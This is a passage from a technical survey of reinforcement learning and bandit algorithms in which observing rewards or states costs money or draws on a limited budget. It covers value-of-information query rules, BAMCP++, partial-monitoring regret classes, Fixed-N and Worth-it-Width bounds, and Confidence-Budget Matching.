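N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c.

E is the number of episodes left, k sets how readily the agent queries, and VOI is the expected gain per episode from knowing a given reward exactly. An unavoidable reward has a VOI of zero, so the agent never queries it.

They estimate VOI in two ways. The greedy estimate compares the agent as it is now with the same agent after it learns this one reward. The omniscient estimate compares an agent that knows every reward except this one with an agent that knows them all. Suppose one route pays a known 1.5, while another passes two places that each pay 0 or 1 with equal probability. Learning that one of the places pays 1 only brings the second route level with the first, so the greedy estimate is zero for both places and the agent never looks at either. The omniscient estimate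 is 0.125 for each. But knowing both rewards is worth only 0.125 in total, because the second route is better only when both places pay, so the omniscient estimate counts the same gain twice. (The example is invented.)

The formula also seems to allow too many queries when k is 1, the value used in the experiments. The total query cost, N times c, then equals E times VOI, which is the most that exact knowledge of the reward could be worth. An agent that incurred this full cost would have no net gain from querying.

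The results fit this reading. Krueger and colleagues ran 4,096 episodes, at query costs of 1 and 10, in several small environments. The VOI methods did best in "long-Y", a ten-step path with a fork near the end, because they didn't query in the unavoidable states. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, they collected more reward than their rivals but made so many queries that they scored lower once query costs were subtracted. The better method there simulated the remaining episodes with various numbers of queries per action and picked the number that did best. Never querying also did remarkably well in the chain when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

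### Planning with beliefs as part of the state

Schulze and Evans take a more principled approach. They turn the problem into a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each state combines the environment's state with the agent's current beliefs. An unpaid action returns a blank symbol instead of a reward and leaves the agent's beliefs about rewards unchanged. A paid action returns the reward minus c and leads to a state with better-informed beliefs, so it can be worth more than the unpaid version. An agent that solved this larger MDP exactly would choose optimally when to pay.

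To approximate the solution, they start with BAMCP, a tree-search method by Guez and colleagues. Before each real action, BAMCP simulates the future many times. Each simulation draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and works down a tree of actions and outcomes, favouring actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the existing tree, a simple default policy plays out the remaining steps (a "rollout"). BAMCP then uses the total return to update its estimates for all the actions along the way.

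This converges to the Bayes-optimal behaviour with unlimited simulations, but with a realistic number it queries far too rarely. A simulated query subtracts c immediately, and the agent can recover that only by using the answer over many later steps. The rollouts don't use the answer, because the default policy is just as likely to play the other arm even if a simulated arm has given a reward ten times out of ten. The search therefore estimates that queries only lose reward, and soon stops trying them.

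The default policy is a Q-learner, so it could in principle improve with experience, but it trains only on rewards the agent has actually observed. The agent must pay to observe a reward, and it pays only if the simulations suggest that paying is worthwhile. Schulze and Evans call this a vicious circle.

Their corrected version, BAMCP++, waits for the results of several rollouts before the search chooses among the actions at a new point in the tree, so that a few unlucky simulations don't rule out querying. It also gives each simulation its own copy of the Q-learner, which trains on the rewards revealed in that simulation. If a simulated query shows that an arm is good, the rest of that simulation tends to play the arm, so its total reward reflects the benefit of the query. Rollouts with learning take longer to run.

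Plain BAMCP has the same weakness even when the agent always sees its reward. Schulze and Evans also tested it on an ordinary problem of this kind, in which the agent chooses between two loops and must complete all of the better one to collect its reward. BAMCP did well with loops of four steps, as earlier work had found, but its score fell rapidly as the loops got longer and ended up no better than a simple Q-learner's. In this problem too, exploring helps only if the agent goes on to exploit what it finds, and random rollouts don't simulate that.

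### How well the methods did

Schulze and Evans first compared BAMCP and BAMCP++ on a bandit with two arms, whose success rates were 0.2 and 0.8. Each query cost 0.5, the horizon went up to 40 rounds, and each decision used 200,000 simulations. Over 100 runs, BAMCP++ mostly scored close to an agent that always plays the better arm but pays for three queries. At 40 rounds that agent would earn 30.5, while random play would earn 20. BAMCP scored closer to random play. With a horizon of 30, the Bayes-optimal agent always queries in the first few rounds, but BAMCP almost never did.

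BAMCP++ was near-optimal only with more than about 15 rounds. At 12 rounds the optimal agent would still pay to see its reward, but with so little time left, a query is worth its price only if the agent plays almost perfectly afterwards, which happens in few of the simulated futures. Even at 15 rounds, after 100,000 simulations, the search wrongly rated not paying as the better first move.

Tucker and colleagues later repeated this test with the mind-changing cost heuristic. It did better than BAMCP++, mainly because it was already close to the three-query score at horizons where BAMCP++ was still at chance level. The heuristic is a one-line inequality and needs far less computation than BAMCP++'s elaborate search, which had no advantage on this problem.

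The results were different in larger environments. On a three-state Late Fork, BAMCP++ learned to pay sometimes at the fork and never at the unavoidable steps, even when it had to learn where its actions led. Schulze and Evans then compared it with two rules added to an ordinary Q-learner. First-N pays the first N times it takes each action in each state. The other rule adapts the mind-changing cost heuristic to MDPs and pays everywhere until the largest possible gain over the remaining episodes no longer covers the cost of an assumed number of queries. The table shows average returns after query costs in the random MDPs and some of the forks, with c = 0.5 throughout.

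| Environment | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing cost heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork (size 4), 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork (size 4), 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork (size 5), 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork (size 5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The random MDPs had five states and three actions. BAMCP++ earned more on them without querying more often, which suggests that it chose its queries better. However, its prior was the distribution that generated these MDPs, and a real agent would rarely know that much. The heuristic queried far too often unless Schulze and Evans tuned it to each kind of environment, and the table shows its tuned results.

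First-N overtook BAMCP++ in every fork when the number of episodes rose from 30 to 50. In the largest Early Fork, where the maximum return is 50, BAMCP++ fell ten points behind. Schulze and Evans attribute this to the size of the search. BAMCP++ had to plan over 250 steps in a ten-state environment but still had only 200,000 simulations per decision, so it was less likely to find a good plan. First-N wastes queries on unimportant states, but with more episodes it has longer to make up for their cost.

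Schulze and Evans add that their test problems suited First-N. Every reward was either a success or a failure, so none was much noisier than another, and the best actions were seldom very close in value. A single N, tuned on the random MDPs, therefore worked nearly everywhere. If some rewards varied a thousand times as much as others, an agent would have to query some actions far more often than others, which First-N can't do.

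### Unequal prices and predicted rewards

Later work on bandits has mostly studied how much a query cost slows learning, but some of it also relaxes the original assumptions. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) lets the price depend on the action. For example, an expert may need hours to check a long mathematical derivation by a language model but only seconds to check a short factual answer. If similar actions have similar rewards, the agent may not need to buy the expensive observation, because it can infer the reward from cheaper observations of similar actions.

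Their algorithm C3-GP models these similarities. It takes the action with the best guaranteed reward and compares it to alternatives that could plausibly beat it, penalising those that are expensive to observe. It stops paying when no alternative's possible advantage is large enough. In one simulation, its total loss, including query costs, barely changed as the highest price rose, while the losses of two algorithms by Tucker and colleagues grew. Schur and colleagues designed this simulation so that the expensive actions differed little in reward, which is the most favourable case for C3-GP. They also built a bandit from power-plant data, with 16 actions and prices drawn at random between 1 and 5. C3-GP again lost less than the older algorithms at every horizon they tried.

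Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022), in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of missing rewards by training the agent on predicted ones. They work on tasks such as improving molecules, where a computer needs seconds to minutes to calculate a single reward. A neural network learns to predict the reward from a small initial set of examples. An ordinary Q-learning method then works, because the agent receives a predicted reward at every step.

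A learning agent soon reaches molecules unlike those in the initial set, where the predictions may be badly wrong. Eberhard and colleagues therefore calculate the true reward for a few of the states that the agent has recently visited and retrain the network. They found this step crucial. However, the experimenter sets the schedule for how many true rewards to calculate, so the method doesn't determine when another observation is worth making.

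### Paying to see the state

In a related problem, the agent sees its reward for free but must pay to find out what state it is in. A doctor, for example, may have to order an expensive test before choosing a treatment. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) gives each action a measured and an unmeasured version. If the agent measures, it learns the next state and records it in a model of where its actions lead. Otherwise, it guesses the next state from that model.

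Bellinger and colleagues use a Q-learning agent that does pay to measure, because the values of its measured actions start slightly above those of the unmeasured ones. The measured actions lose this advantage as the costs accumulate, ideally after the model has become accurate. On a short deterministic chain, the agent stopped measuring within 30 episodes. On a deterministic 8×8 grid with holes to avoid, it ended up making 10.5 measurements over 18.5 steps per episode, while ordinary Q-learning took 14.0 steps and measured at each one. The agent therefore seems to have saved on measurements partly by taking a less direct route. When movement on the grid was random, the starting advantage had to be 10 instead of the usual 0.1 to give the model time to settle.

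Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, explain why paying for states differs from paying for rewards. As an agent's estimate of an average reward improves, the value of another observation falls, and the probability that it pays goes to zero. But a state can change at random, so an agent may need to keep measuring it even if it knows the environment perfectly. Suppose a fair coin flip sets a machine to one of two modes each round, and the agent earns 1 if it picks the matching action. Without looking, it earns 0.5 per round on average. If looking costs 0.2, it earns 0.8 per round by looking every time, and this remains the better choice however much experience it has.

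In a standard form of the problem, introduced by Nam and colleagues in 2021, the agent can buy an exact view of the state at a fixed price. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) treats this as a special case of a broader model in which each action has its own probability of revealing the state. The choice of whether to buy a view becomes a choice between two paired actions, one that always reveals the state and has the price subtracted from its reward, and one that never reveals it.

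Gao and colleagues do not assume a fixed penalty for each query. In their main application, an app that encourages physical activity can send a survey to find out how committed a user currently is. Sending the survey has no immediate penalty, but frequent surveys burden users and may make them less engaged later. The agent therefore has to learn the penalty from the survey's effect on future states.

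## How much does paying for feedback slow learning down?

When feedback costs money, no query strategy can keep an agent's regret as low as in an ordinary bandit. The general theory of how fast regret must then grow with the horizon T is partial monitoring, which models repeated decisions where the agent may never see how well it did. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) defines such a game by two tables, both known to the agent. For each combination of action and outcome, one table gives the loss (the negative of the reward) and the other gives the signal the agent receives. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. The agent then sees the signal, but not the outcome or the loss.

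In an ordinary bandit the two tables are the same, because the signal is the loss. The moderation software from the earlier examples can face quite different games. Suppose that each message with a new phrase is an insult with some fixed, unknown probability, and that every mistake costs 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Action | Loss if harmless | Loss if an insult | Signal if users report insults | Signal if nobody reports |
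|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 0 | 1 | reveals which it was | blank |
| Hide | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
| Show, then pay for a review | c | 1 + c | reveals which it was | reveals which it was |

### Local and global observability

The better choice depends on the average loss from showing a message minus the average loss from hiding it. This difference is −1 for a harmless message and +1 for an insult, so on average it equals the share of insults minus the share of harmless messages. If users report insults, the software can estimate it from the messages it shows. If nobody reports them, neither showing nor hiding a message reveals whether it was an insult, so the software can estimate the difference only from reviews.

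A game is globally observable if the agent can estimate the difference between any two actions, even if this requires playing actions it knows to be bad. Local observability is a stricter condition on neighbouring actions. Two actions are neighbours if the situations that favour one share a border with those that favour the other, and the two are tied for best along that border. For each such pair, the agent must be able to estimate the difference by playing only those two actions, or others that are just as good whenever the two are tied for best.

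Bartók and colleagues give a test for this that uses the tables. Each signal that an action can produce gets a row, with a 1 for every outcome that leads to the signal and a 0 for every other outcome. The agent can estimate a difference in losses if that difference is a weighted sum of the rows for the actions it may use. When users report insults, showing a message has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the difference (−1, 1) is −1 times the first row plus 1 times the second. When nobody reports insults, showing and hiding each have only the row (1, 1), no multiple of which equals (−1, 1).

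The worst-case regret of any game with finitely many actions and outcomes then grows in one of four ways. The last two columns give the size of the growth term without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Regime | Condition | Order of worst-case regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | one action is always best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | locally observable | T^(1/2) | 100 | 1,000 |
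| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

No finite game falls between these classes, so none has a worst-case regret of order T^0.6, for instance. The moderation game is easy with reports from users, hard with only paid reviews, and hopeless with neither.

A game can be hard even without a fee for feedback. In dynamic pricing, a seller names a price and learns only whether the customer bought. To compare the lowest price with the third-lowest, the seller has to know how many customers would pay the lowest price and no more, and how many would go up to the second-lowest. The seller can separate those groups only by charging the second-lowest price, even if it is clearly worse than the two prices being compared. A game can also be hopeless even when the agent sees a lot. Bartók and colleagues give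 an example with six outcomes, where the signals identify four but never distinguish the fifth from the sixth. The two actions differ by 3 under one of those last two outcomes and by 5 under the other, so the agent can't work out which action is better on average.

Bartók and colleagues proved the classification for outcomes drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For outcomes that an adversary chooses in advance, their proof does not cover games with duplicate actions or actions that can tie for best but never be the sole best. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered these games in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2019) and corrected errors in earlier analyses.

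Tables are impractical for larger problems. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a bandit with k success-or-failure arms needs 2^k outcomes, one for every combination of results, which is more than a million for 20 arms. In the linear version, each action's reward is a weighted sum of a few unknown numbers, and each observation is a noisy measurement of another weighted sum of them. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, show that the same four rates apply to linear games with finitely many actions, and that their algorithm, information-directed sampling, achieves the best possible rate in every regime up to logarithmic factors. In one of their examples, an agent picks two options at a time and learns only which is better. The game is easy if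 the agent may compare any two options and hard if it may compare only adjacent ones, because it then has to link distant options through a chain of comparisons.

### Apple tasting

The easy version of the moderation game is called apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the learner labels each item 0 or 1 and sees the true label only if it chose 1. A bank that screens payments faces the same problem if it learns whether a payment was fraudulent only by investigating it. Investigating reveals the true label, and it is also the correct choice when the payment is fraudulent.

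Paying for a review is different because it always costs c more than just showing the message, so it is never the best action in itself.

A rough calculation explains why a fixed charge per observation changes the rate. To tell apart two actions whose average losses differ by Δ, an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations. In apple tasting, each trial of the wrong action loses Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ in total to find out which action is better. If it doesn't try to find out, it loses at most TΔ over T rounds. The worst gap is the one at which these two losses are equal, Δ = 1/√T, and the loss there is √T. When each observation costs c regardless of the gap, finding out costs c/Δ². This equals TΔ at Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), where the loss is c^(1/3)T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds with c = 1, the worst gap is about 0.05 and the loss about 464, compared with 0.01 and 100 in apple tasting.

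Kirschner and colleagues describe a different version of "apple tasting" with the opposite result. In their version, a tasted apple can't be sold, so tasting has a fixed cost whether the apple is good or rotten. They list this as a standard example of a hard game.

A fixed price for information doesn't always make a game hard, though. Suppose a moderator answers before the software acts, and the software then handles the message correctly at a total cost of 0.3. If 40% of the messages are insults, showing every message loses an average of 0.4 per message, hiding every message loses 0.6, and asking every time loses 0.3. Asking is the best action over a range of insult rates, so the game is easy by the test above. At a price of 0.6, asking is never best, because the better of always showing and always hiding loses at most 0.5, and the game is hard again. The slower rate therefore applies to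 queries that only inform later decisions. A query that also improves the present decision, like the expert queries described earlier, can avoid the slower rate if its price is low enough.

### How many labels to buy

Tucker and colleagues derive the effect of the price from a simple strategy they call Fixed-N. The agent runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and pays to observe the reward in each of the first n rounds. It then continues with the same algorithm but doesn't pay to observe any more rewards.

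Suppose the algorithm's regret over n rounds with feedback is at most K√n, where K is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the number of arms. Its average loss per round is then at most K/√n. Tucker and colleagues assume that this average gets no worse once the labels stop, which is true of optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling. It excludes methods that first explore at random and then commit. Total regret, including the bill for labels, is then at most

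cn + K√n + (T − n)·K/√n = cn + TK/√n.

More labels increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative c − (TK/2)·n^(−3/2) to zero gives

n = (TK/2c)^(2/3).

At this n the second term is exactly twice the first, so the bound equals 3cn, or 3c^(1/3)(TK/2)^(2/3). It grows as c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

With T = 10,000 and K = 1, an agent that pays 1 per label buys about 292 labels, and the bound is about 877. Of this, 292 is the cost of labels and 585 is the reward lost by playing worse arms. At a price of 8, the agent buys about 73 labels and the bound is about 1,754. Raising the price eightfold therefore cuts the number of labels to a quarter and doubles the bound. With free feedback, the bound would be K√T, or 100.

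The formula isn't useful when the price of a label is very low or very high. Below a price of 0.005 in this example, it recommends buying more labels than there are rounds (10,000), so the agent should buy one in every round, and regret returns to the ordinary rate. Above a price of about 1,480, the bound exceeds 10,000. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so an agent that never buys a label can't lose more than that, even if it always plays the worst arm.

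K = 1 is also optimistic. Tucker and colleagues' experiments used a formula that gives K ≈ 37 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. At a price of 1, Fixed-N then buys more than 3,200 labels, and its bound is about 9,700, hardly better than no guarantee.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

Tucker and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order c^(1/3)T^(2/3). Their proof uses k coins that pay 1 for heads. One coin, chosen at random, lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, and the others are fair. Flipping a fair coin earns ε/2 less on average than flipping the biased one, but the agent doesn't know which coin is biased.

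The proof starts from an imaginary world in which all the coins are fair. The agent makes T flips in total, so at most a third of the coins have an expected number of flips above 3T/k. The coin that is biased in the real world is therefore one of the others with probability at least 2/3. If it is, the agent flips it at most 6T/k times with probability at least 1/2. So with probability at least 1/3, the agent makes at most 6T/k flips of the coin it should be flipping.

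In the real world the agent can do better only by using the feedback it has paid for. After n observed flips, the probability of any event differs between the two worlds by at most ε√n, so the agent neglects the biased coin with probability at least 1/3 − ε√n. If it buys fewer than 1/(36ε²) labels, that probability is at least 1/6, and with 12 coins it loses at least Tε/24 on average. If it buys more, the labels alone cost at least c/(36ε²). Setting ε = (c/T)^(1/3) makes both amounts a fixed fraction of c^(1/3)T^(2/3), so the agent's loss is at least of that order either way.

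The T^(2/3) part was already known from partial monitoring, and Tucker and colleagues present the dependence on the price as new. A cube root of the price had in fact appeared nine years earlier in a related model with adversarial rewards. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), let the agent look at any number of the N arms in each round, including arms it didn't play, for c each. The rewards can follow any pattern, and regret compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. Their algorithm's regret is of order

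(cN ln N)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T ln N),

and they prove that this is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. If looking is free, only the second term remains, because the agent can then watch every arm in every round. As the price rises, the first term takes over.

### Knowing when to stop

Fixed-N buys the same number of labels whether one arm is obviously better or the arms are nearly identical. In both cases it could often stop sooner, because an obvious winner needs few observations and a near-tie isn't worth resolving. The Worth-it-Width algorithm of Tucker and colleagues takes advantage of this. Telling apart two arms with a gap of Δ takes at most about 8 log(2kT/δ)/Δ² labels, where k is the number of arms and δ is the accepted probability of error. Committing to the wrong arm loses TΔ. The labels may cost more than the mistake if Δ is below

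w = (8c·log(2kT/δ)/T)^(1/3).

This width is about 0.21 for two arms, 10,000 rounds, a price of 1 and δ = 0.5. At that gap, the labels and the mistake could each cost about 2,080.

The agent keeps a plausible range for each arm's average reward and treats the arm with the highest lower end as the leader. If no other arm's upper end exceeds the leader's lower end by more than w, the agent commits to the leader for good. Otherwise it buys a label for either the leader or the arm with the highest upper end, whichever it has observed less.

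Tucker and colleagues tested agents that lacked parts of this rule. The first played optimistically and bought labels until the two arms' ranges no longer overlapped. It did no better than an agent that always pays, because an optimistic agent soon plays the worse arm too rarely for that arm's range to shrink and separate from the other. The second balanced its observations between the two arms but had no minimum width. It matched Worth-it-Width when the gap was large but did considerably worse when the gap was small, because it kept paying to resolve a difference that hardly mattered.

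They also propose a more flexible rule, Delta Max Regret, which buys a label if

(T − t)·[Φ(now) − Φ(after one more label)] > c.

Here Φ is an upper bound on the loss per round, so the left side is the reduction in the worst possible future loss. This resembles the expected value of sample information, but it uses a worst-case bound instead of a Bayesian average over beliefs. The paper proves regret rates for Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width but not for this rule.

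The main experiments used two arms with success rates of 0.5 plus or minus half the gap, horizons from 1,000 to 100,000, and 20 runs per setting. Delta Max Regret always did at least as well as Worth-it-Width, and clearly better at small gaps. Neither rule beat the mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues in every setting. The heuristic commits earlier and picks the wrong arm much more often, which does little harm when the gap is small or the horizon short. Delta Max Regret did better than the heuristic with larger gaps and longer horizons. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) show in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* that Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better than the heuristic at prices up to 1, and worse at higher prices.

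Over very short horizons, the rules from worst-case theory failed. On the bandit that Schulze and Evans had used, with at most 40 rounds, all three scored below random play at their usual settings. Delta Max Regret and Fixed-N matched or beat the heuristic only after Tucker and colleagues raised δ to values as high as 250. Because δ is supposed to be a probability, values above 1 made it an ordinary tuning parameter, and the guarantees no longer applied.

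### Why the queries can come first

In all these strategies, the agent asks first and then stops for good. Schur and colleagues prove that asking first does not increase expected regret for a bandit whose reward distributions never change. Any strategy that spreads its queries over time has a counterpart with the same expected regret that makes them all at the start and then plays only one arm.

The proof runs the original strategy as a simulation inside the new one. Whenever the simulated strategy buys an observation, the new agent plays that arm, pays, and passes on the result. Whenever the simulated strategy plays an arm without paying, the new agent records the arm without using up a real round. Skipping these rounds doesn't change the distribution of what the simulated strategy observes, because an unpaid round reveals nothing and an arm's rewards have the same distribution in every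 round. Once the simulation has finished all T rounds, the new agent picks one of the recorded plays at random and repeats that arm in every remaining round.

Suppose a strategy for ten rounds pays for feedback in rounds 1, 4 and 7. In the seven unpaid rounds, it plays arm A twice and arm B five times. A second agent makes the same three queries in rounds 1 to 3. It then picks A with probability 2/7 or B with probability 5/7 and plays that arm for the remaining seven rounds. On average it plays A twice and B five times in those rounds, so its expected loss is the same, though its actual loss varies more. An agent that instead commits to the arm that looks best after all three answers can usually do better than the original strategy, which had to play some of its unpaid rounds before it had all three.

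The argument fails when the context changes from round to round. If a new phrase first appears in message 400, the software can't pay for feedback on it during the first three messages. It also can't commit to a single arm, because the right action depends on the message. Drifting rewards cause a similar problem, since an early answer may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. With adversarial rewards, an agent that made all its queries at the start would learn nothing about later changes.

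In such settings an agent may do better to hold back some queries even if their number is unlimited. Kirschner and colleagues study games in which the context varies at random and the agent knows how often each context occurs. If the agent can learn nothing in the present context, or only at a high cost, it can act on its best guess and wait for a context in which it can compare the same actions at low cost. Such a game can be globally observable even if it includes contexts in which, taken alone, the agent could not learn to act well.

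For contextual bandits, Tucker and colleagues adapted Delta Max Regret to rewards that are a weighted sum of an item's features. The agent computes its maximum uncertainty about any possible item and buys a label for the current item if that would reduce the maximum by enough. They tested the method on records from Yahoo's front page. The site had displayed articles at random, which let them fairly simulate other ways of choosing articles. Over 1,000 rounds with 20 articles to choose from, at label prices of 0.01 and 0.1, the agent did about as well as a linear model trained on all the data at no charge. Fixed-N improved over time but bought far more labels than it needed. The linear model is a demanding standard for a method that also assumes linear rewards, but a more flexible model might have chosen better articles than either.

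### When prices differ between actions

Algorithms designed for a single price can still handle unequal prices if they treat every observation as if it had the highest price, but their guarantees then get worse with each increase in that price, even if it affects only one action. Schur and colleagues replace the highest price with a measure that they call the cost-adjusted information gain:

Γ = ∫ γ({actions that cost at least v}) dv, from v = 0 to the highest price.

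For a set of actions, γ is the most that T observations of those actions could reduce the agent's uncertainty about their rewards. It is large if the rewards are unrelated and small if a few observations reveal most of the information about them. Suppose observing some actions costs 5 and observing the rest costs 1. Then Γ is 1 times the γ of all the actions plus 4 times the γ of the expensive ones, so the extra cost raises Γ only to the extent that the expensive actions are hard to learn about.

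If the arms are unrelated, Γ is at most proportional to the sum of their prices. With nine arms that cost 1 and one that costs 91, the sum is 100. An algorithm that assumes all ten arms have the highest price uses a sum of 910 instead. Since regret grows with the cube root of the sum, using each arm's actual price roughly halves the regret bound.

C3-GP, the algorithm for unequal prices described earlier, has regret of order Γ^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Schur and colleagues prove that this is essentially the best possible for unrelated arms. It is not known whether the same holds for related arms, because nobody has yet worked out how much can be learned in general about expensive actions from cheap observations. The C3-GP bound also improves on earlier ones when all prices are equal. With eight times as many unrelated arms, it doubles, whereas the bounds of Tucker and colleagues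 quadruple, according to Schur and colleagues.

In Schur and colleagues' simulations, the arms had random positions in a square, and arms close to each other had similar rewards. As they added arms to the same square, the regret of C3-GP rose only slightly, while that of Worth-it-Width rose quickly because it learns about every arm separately. C3-GP also had lower regret than Worth-it-Width and Fixed-N at every horizon they tried, with both equal and unequal prices. The equal-price result is more informative, because with unequal prices the older algorithms had to assume the highest price for every arm, which they were not designed to do. Even with equal prices, though, smooth rewards favor an algorithm that models the similarity between arms, which Worth-it-Width cannot use.

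### From a rate to a single decision

A worst-case rate describes the hardest problem for a given horizon, and that problem changes as the horizon grows. At a price of 1, the worst gap is about 0.05 over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over a million. Most agents, however, face a fixed gap. Schur and colleagues show that for unrelated arms with fixed gaps, the best achievable regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of T. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, the logarithm grows by half, while T^(2/3) grows about 22-fold.

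In their formula, each inferior arm contributes an amount proportional to (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is its gap to the best arm and c is the price of feedback. Small gaps therefore add much more than large ones. At a price of 1, the expression equals 110 for a gap of 0.1 and 6 for a gap of 0.5. The best arm adds its own term, c divided by the square of the smallest gap, because the agent also has to pay to confirm that this arm is the best.

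The constants that a rate omits can be just as important. With 12 coins, 10,000 rounds and a price of 1, the lower-bound proof shows only that the loss is at least about 31. The Fixed-N bound for the same horizon and price was 877, even with an unrealistically small K. Both bounds are of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3), but they don't settle whether an agent should expect to lose a few dozen or nearly a thousand.

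The rate is more useful for planning a whole system. By the Fixed-N formula, a chat service that grows 100-fold, from 10,000 messages to a million, needs about 22 times as many reviews. With K = 1 and a price of 1, the share of messages reviewed falls from 2.9% to 0.6%. If the price of a review halves, the service should buy about 60% more of them. The 22-fold and 60% increases don't depend on K, but the share of messages reviewed does.

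A single decision depends on quantities that don't appear in the rate. In the earlier cases of the new phrase, the value of one answer depends on the stakes and on the software's belief that the phrase is harmless, but a worst-case bound is the same for every prior belief. The bounds also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Including a loss of 100 from an insult means dividing all the rewards and the query cost by about 100, and the rescaled bound still applies to the total loss over the whole run of messages, not to any single answer.

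## How should a limited number of questions be spent?

Each query an agent makes from a fixed budget leaves one fewer for later. The shadow price is the value of having one more query in the budget. The agent should ask only if the answer is worth at least the shadow price plus the query cost c, which is often zero.

For the new phrase, a moderator's answer was worth 2 in case A, 10 in case B and 0.5 in case C. Suppose queries are free but limited, and the software has advance information that it will face each case once.

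| Queries available | Case A | Case B | Case C | Total expected return | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | explore | hedge | hedge | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | explore | ask | hedge | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | ask | ask | hedge | 20 | 0.5 |
| 3 | ask | ask | ask | 20.5 | 0 |

The shadow price in each row is the amount by which the return rises in the next row. With one query, the shadow price equals the value of the answer in case A, where the software would also benefit from asking but has no query left. Any internal charge above 2 and below 10 would lead to the same choices. If each query also cost 1, the answer in case C would no longer be worth asking for, and the software would leave a third query unused.

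An agent usually doesn't know which questions are coming. Let V(m, r) be the most that m queries can be expected to add over r future phrases. The shadow price of asking now is V(m, r) − V(m − 1, r). Suppose each future phrase is equally likely to resemble A, B or C. With one query left and one phrase to come, a saved query is worth the average of the three values, about 4.2, so the software should explore in case A and keep the query. With two phrases to come, the saved query is worth 6.1. On the last phrase, the shadow price is zero, so the software should ask even in case C. With two queries left and two phrases to come, the shadow price is 2.2, so the software should still explore in case A, although it would have asked there if it had known the other two phrases were B and C.

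A budget also implies a price. In the Fixed-N example, an agent requested about 292 labels at a price of 1 and 73 at a price of 8. By the same bound, one more label would be worth about 1 to an agent with a budget of 292 and about 8 to one with a budget of 73. A designer can therefore set either the price or the budget. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, argue that the budget is often easier to set. For example, a recommendation system annoys its users if it keeps asking for ratings, but there is no clear way to express that annoyance in the same units as the reward.

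### Asking whenever the budget allows

In the model that Efroni and colleagues study, the agent can make at most B(t) queries in total by round t. B(t) never decreases, and unused queries carry over. When the agent has no queries left, it keeps acting but no longer sees its rewards.

For a bandit with k arms, T rounds and a fixed budget of B queries, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order T√(k/B), up to a maximum of order T. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, T√(k/B) is 141 if the agent can query in every round, 283 with 2,500 queries and 1,414 with 100. The proven minimum regret is 1/140 of these figures, so they are more useful for comparing budgets than for predicting losses. The same lower bound holds if the agent has to keep to its budget only on average.

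The simplest strategy is greedy and queries whenever it can. Efroni and colleagues build it from any ordinary learning algorithm. While the agent has queries left, it follows the algorithm and sees its rewards. When it has none, it picks at random one of the policies that the algorithm produced in earlier queried rounds and follows that. If contexts arrive at random and the budget schedule is fixed in advance, greedy querying has regret of order

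√(kT) + Σ √(k/B(t)), summed over t = 1, …, T,

for a bandit, which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. If the allowance grows by one query every four rounds, regret is about twice as high as with a query in every round. Timing matters a great deal, however. A budget that arrives in full at the start gives regret of order T√(k/B), but if the same budget arrives only at the very end, regret grows in proportion to T.

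Greedy querying fails when the supply of queries depends on the context. Suppose half of all messages arrive at night, and night-time users mean something different by a phrase than daytime users do. The service adds one review to the software's allowance with each daytime message and none at night. Greedy software uses each review on the message that came with it, so it never gets a verdict on a night-time message. If each wrong choice adds 1 to the loss and the software is wrong about half of the night-time messages, its total loss over T messages is T/4, even though it had enough reviews for half of all messages.

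Efroni and colleagues prove this T/4 loss for two contexts and two arms, whichever learning algorithm the greedy agent uses. Their proof uses an adversary that reacts to events and controls either the contexts or the budget. In the night-time example, a link between staffing and users has the same effect, though nobody intends it. In an MDP, the starting state of each episode acts as the context, so an adversary can cause a similar loss by choosing where episodes begin.

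### Confidence-Budget Matching

To avoid this failure, Efroni and colleagues propose Confidence-Budget Matching. The agent chooses its action with an ordinary optimistic algorithm. It then queries the reward only if

width of the action's confidence interval ≥ α/√B(t),

where α depends on the size of the problem. For a bandit, α is of order √k and the interval's width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of queries made on that arm. Apart from constants and logarithms, the rule therefore allows a query on an arm only if the agent has queried it fewer than B(t)/k times. Each arm has its own share of the allowance, so the total can't exceed the budget.

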